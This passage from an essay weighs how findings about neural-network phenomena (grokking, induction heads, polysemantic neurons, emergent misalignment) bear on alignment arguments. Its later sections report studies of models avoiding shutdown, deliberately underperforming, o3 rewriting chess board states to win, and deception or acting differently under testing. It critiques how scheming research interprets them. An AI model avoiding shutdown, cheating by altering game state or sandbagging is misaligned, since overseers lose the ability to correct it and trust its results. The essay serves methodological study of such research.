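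The recommendation also assumes that waiting is risky, because the unfinished model might already be able to do harm or the ability might become harder to detect later. Some evidence supports the second possibility, since small transformers have gained and then lost the ability to learn from examples in their input.

Another assumption is that the tests are frequent enough. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in small language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens, so ten tests at equal intervals would have found them already present at the first test. There may be no good way to schedule tests for a harmful ability that nobody has seen form.

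Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, take a different lesson from grokking. They suggest that surprising jumps during training are a reason to look for better measures that would show the steady improvement underneath. Developers could use such a measure as a warning. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate theirs only after analysing the finished network, so it could not have served as a warning during that run.

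Whether these phenomena can support alignment arguments depends on whether harmful abilities develop like the abilities researchers have studied, most of which are simple and harmless. The arguments don't require knowing which explanation of grokking or induction heads is right.

### Reading single neurons

Another inference is that reading single neurons is an unreliable way to find out what a model is doing, because features overlap. The premise that features overlap is the superposition hypothesis, which a later theory could replace. The conclusion also follows from the weaker premise that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input.

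Suppose a neuron is active on every deceptive answer a model gives and also on 1 percent of its other answers, because of superposition or something else unrelated to deception. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, the neuron will be active on those 100 and on 999 others, so only about 9 percent of the answers it flags will be deceptive.

The extra assumption is that the neuron someone wants to read resembles the polysemantic ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence on both sides. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of an animal's task from the activity of many neurons after excluding those that responded selectively to the details. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for performance. But David Bau and colleagues found interpretable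 units that changed a network's behaviour when manipulated. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. This supports checking a neuron before relying on it, but it doesn't justify dismissing all single neurons.

Hu and colleagues also warn against two shortcuts that matter when monitoring a model. The first is assuming that a model uses whatever information researchers can read from it. Language models can encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task. The second is inferring a component's function from what happens when it stops working. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. Language models can also partly compensate for disabled attention heads, so a harmful behaviour that disappears after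 an ablation might come back with further training.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without deciding which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network for a given purpose. A single neuron might then be good enough for controlling some output but useless for detecting deception. Practical advice then depends less on finding the network's true features, but researchers must check each method again for each new purpose.

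### Testing outside the training task

Emergent misalignment suggests that developers should test fine-tuned models on subjects outside the training task. This inference stays closest to its evidence, because the experiments measured how fine-tuned models behave on such subjects. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes much other research on harmful behaviour in AI systems but praises the original study for testing carefully where the behaviour generalizes.

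The inference still assumes that the tests include prompts on which the effect would appear. A developer can try only some of the unlimited prompts outside a training task. Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions but gave many when told to format its answers as code.

Explanations matter when a developer chooses test prompts. If the effect spreads by similarity, the best tests resemble the training data in content or format. If training changes the character a model portrays, questions about its values may be more revealing. A developer could run both kinds of test, but both explanations might still leave out the relevant cue. The choice of tests, and how reassuring a good result is, therefore depend partly on theory, even though the advice to test outside the task does not.

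### When a finding extends to another model

Trott asks what it would mean for a finding about one model's mechanism to hold in another, and distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same thing.
- **Development:** they form at similar points in training.
- **Position:** they are in similar layers.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
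- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of possible parameters.

Trott tested two of these on previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The study covered nine random seeds at each of four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott averaged the attention from each token after the first to the token before it, then tracked the strongest head in each model through training.

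The timing was very similar, with an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between those for models of different sizes. The heads formed somewhat earlier and became stronger in larger models. The heads' positions varied more than their timing, and in the smallest models they tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer, depending on the seed. Claims about when these heads form therefore extend better across these models than claims about where they form.

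This is good evidence about a narrow group of models that share a design and training data. Trott chose this group as an easy case and acknowledges that the study measured only attention, not what the heads contribute to predictions. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 2,000 times as large as the largest model tested. Trott also notes that the models available for study aren't a representative sample of possible models, because organizations build them for their own research or commercial purposes.

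Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when conditions change. In work they cite, circuits carried out fairly consistent algorithms across training and model size, even when the components involved changed. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained separately can find different directions that together cover much the same space. Researchers who want a finding to last should therefore state it at the level where it is stable, for example by saying that some heads in a model complete repeated sequences rather than that the third head in layer five does.

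Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by repeating the test on every new model. Trott considers the objection that automated methods will make this so quick that nobody will need to generalize, and replies that researchers would still want to know what makes two models alike. Repeating the test is also of limited use for safety because nobody can run it until the model exists.

### Phenomena that rarely occur in practice

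Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that some famous phenomena matter much for real systems. They discuss grokking, double descent and lottery tickets. In double descent, error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as networks get more parameters. This pattern usually disappears with suitable regularization, and studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a smaller one that would reach the same accuracy if trained alone. But the original method for finding the small network requires training the large one first, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Jeffares and van der Schaar say that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed.

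Some researchers think such phenomena are useful mainly for testing broad theories. Double descent, for example, led others to reconsider the principle that a model's predictions only get worse once it passes a certain complexity. To parody narrower explanations, the same researchers rounded a network's parameters and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked performance on new examples in one case of double descent and one of grokking, but nobody would expect to learn anything about other networks from it.

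This objection reverses the argument that these phenomena give alignment arguments a secure footing, because it values the phenomena for what they contribute to theory. But it applies only to what Jeffares and van der Schaar call edge cases. These don't include polysemantic neurons and induction heads, which occur in ordinary language models, or emergent misalignment, which researchers found in a commercial one.

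A defender can also use grokking purely as a counterexample to the claim that a network that stays at chance on new examples for a long time will never improve on them. One sound case is enough to refute that claim. The critic can answer that many things are possible, and that developers with limited time need to know which are likely.

They also want researchers to catalogue phenomena more thoroughly by recording exactly where each occurs, measuring what changes it and sharing code that reproduces it. Anyone who wants to base conclusions on phenomena would need the same catalogue.

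### Collecting facts without a paradigm

Kuhn's account of early science gives reason to doubt that such a catalogue would contain the right things. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argues that without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a subject seem equally relevant, so researchers collect them almost at random. Seventeenth-century natural histories of heat listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complex to explain for a long time. They also listed effects that nobody can now confirm.

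These histories also left out facts that later mattered. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect seemed mechanical. Kuhn accepts that such fact-gathering was essential to the origin of many sciences, but says it only occasionally produced facts clear enough to lead to a first paradigm.

Kuhn contrasts it with the invention of the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Some experimenters thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, and at least two of them independently developed the jar in the early 1740s. Kuhn thinks someone exploring at random might never have found the jar.

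The Leyden jar supports the other side too. The fluid theory led people to discover that the jar stores charge, and it still does, though physicists later gave up the theory. Kuhn's point is therefore mostly about what researchers will find, and less about whether they should believe it.

In alignment research, missing a phenomenon can be the more serious problem. A list of well-established phenomena might leave out the most dangerous one, just as most early histories of electricity left out the fact that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment only by accident. Williams and colleagues offer a partial answer, saying that the search for a mechanism typically begins with identifying and characterizing a phenomenon. They recommend studies designed to map unexpected behaviour in unusual cases and patterns of failure. Such studies are much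 more directed than random collecting, but their direction comes partly from ideas about which mechanisms might exist.

If Sharkey is right that interpretability already has a paradigm, Kuhn's criticism that facts are gathered at random doesn't apply to it. But the catalogue of facts might still be incomplete, because the paradigm would influence which ones researchers notice.

### Scheming and the ape-language studies

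Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers studying AI scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) often describe what they see in terms the evidence doesn't support. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Observers recorded such feats without working out how often they would happen by chance.

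The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's well-known sequence of 16 signs repeated a request for an orange and had no sentence structure.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in several studies of AI models. In some, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a harmless story, where the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavered in the same way, nobody would call it dangerous. In another study, researchers told models to answer some questions badly and the models did, which might only show that models follow instructions.

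Some of the evidence is stronger when stated as a plain description of behavior. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board state in 74 percent of its games against a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often tried to cheat this way, but they object that the study's definition of hacking also covers unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. The frequent attempts to change the board in this setting are a candidate phenomenon, and calling them scheming adds an explanation.

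Defenders can therefore treat the criticism as advice about how to describe phenomena, but the plain description may not support the conclusion they want. Developers need to know whether a model would work against them in situations unlike the experiment, and knowing how often it cheats at chess isn't enough to tell them.

The word "deception" raises the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing a false belief, and that whether models have intentions is controversial. Researchers could instead call a model deceptive if it keeps giving answers that predictably mislead users. They could detect this from behaviour alone, but researchers who look for deception in a model's internal states are relying on the definition that requires intent.

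Summerfield and colleagues also answer the objection that single incidents are enough when the worst case is severe. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern can show which. They admit that their comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI capabilities grow quickly and waiting for every control experiment can make a study less useful. In 2025, they still thought the field put too much weight on speed. An incident might justify an easy precaution before researchers have established a phenomenon, but taking the precaution is not evidence that the phenomenon is real.

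They also ask for a clearer theory of scheming. Much of what they want is an account of what would count as scheming and how to test for it. Researchers can agree on that without knowing what inside a model would cause scheming, so this part of the request is compatible with studying phenomena first.

### How much theory the extension needs

People who want to rely on phenomena can point out that the three recommendations are mostly advice about testing. A harmful effect only has to be likely and serious enough to be worth checking for. If it doesn't occur in the next model, the test will usually show that, and the developer will have lost some time. Relying on an explanatory theory would raise the same problem, because a theory developed on small networks also has to hold in larger ones. Explanations of grokking, for example, have changed much more than the two accuracy curves they try to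 explain.

Sceptics can reply that advice to test more is a modest result. Alignment researchers also want to know whether a training method will keep working as models become much more capable, and whether a model that passes its tests will behave well when the stakes are higher. Repeating an experiment on each new model may not answer those questions, because the results may come too late or the model may behave differently because it is being tested. To apply earlier results to a new situation, researchers have to know which differences between the old situation and the new one matter. That requires knowing how the phenomenon depends on other factors, which is what an explanatory theory shows by Bogen and Woodward's own definition.

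Defenders can reply that researchers can measure how a phenomenon depends on model size or training data before they can explain it, just as an experimenter can plot lead's melting point against pressure without a theory of metals. Sceptics will say that a curve fitted to such measurements is reliable only within the measured range, and that the models they worry about most are outside it.
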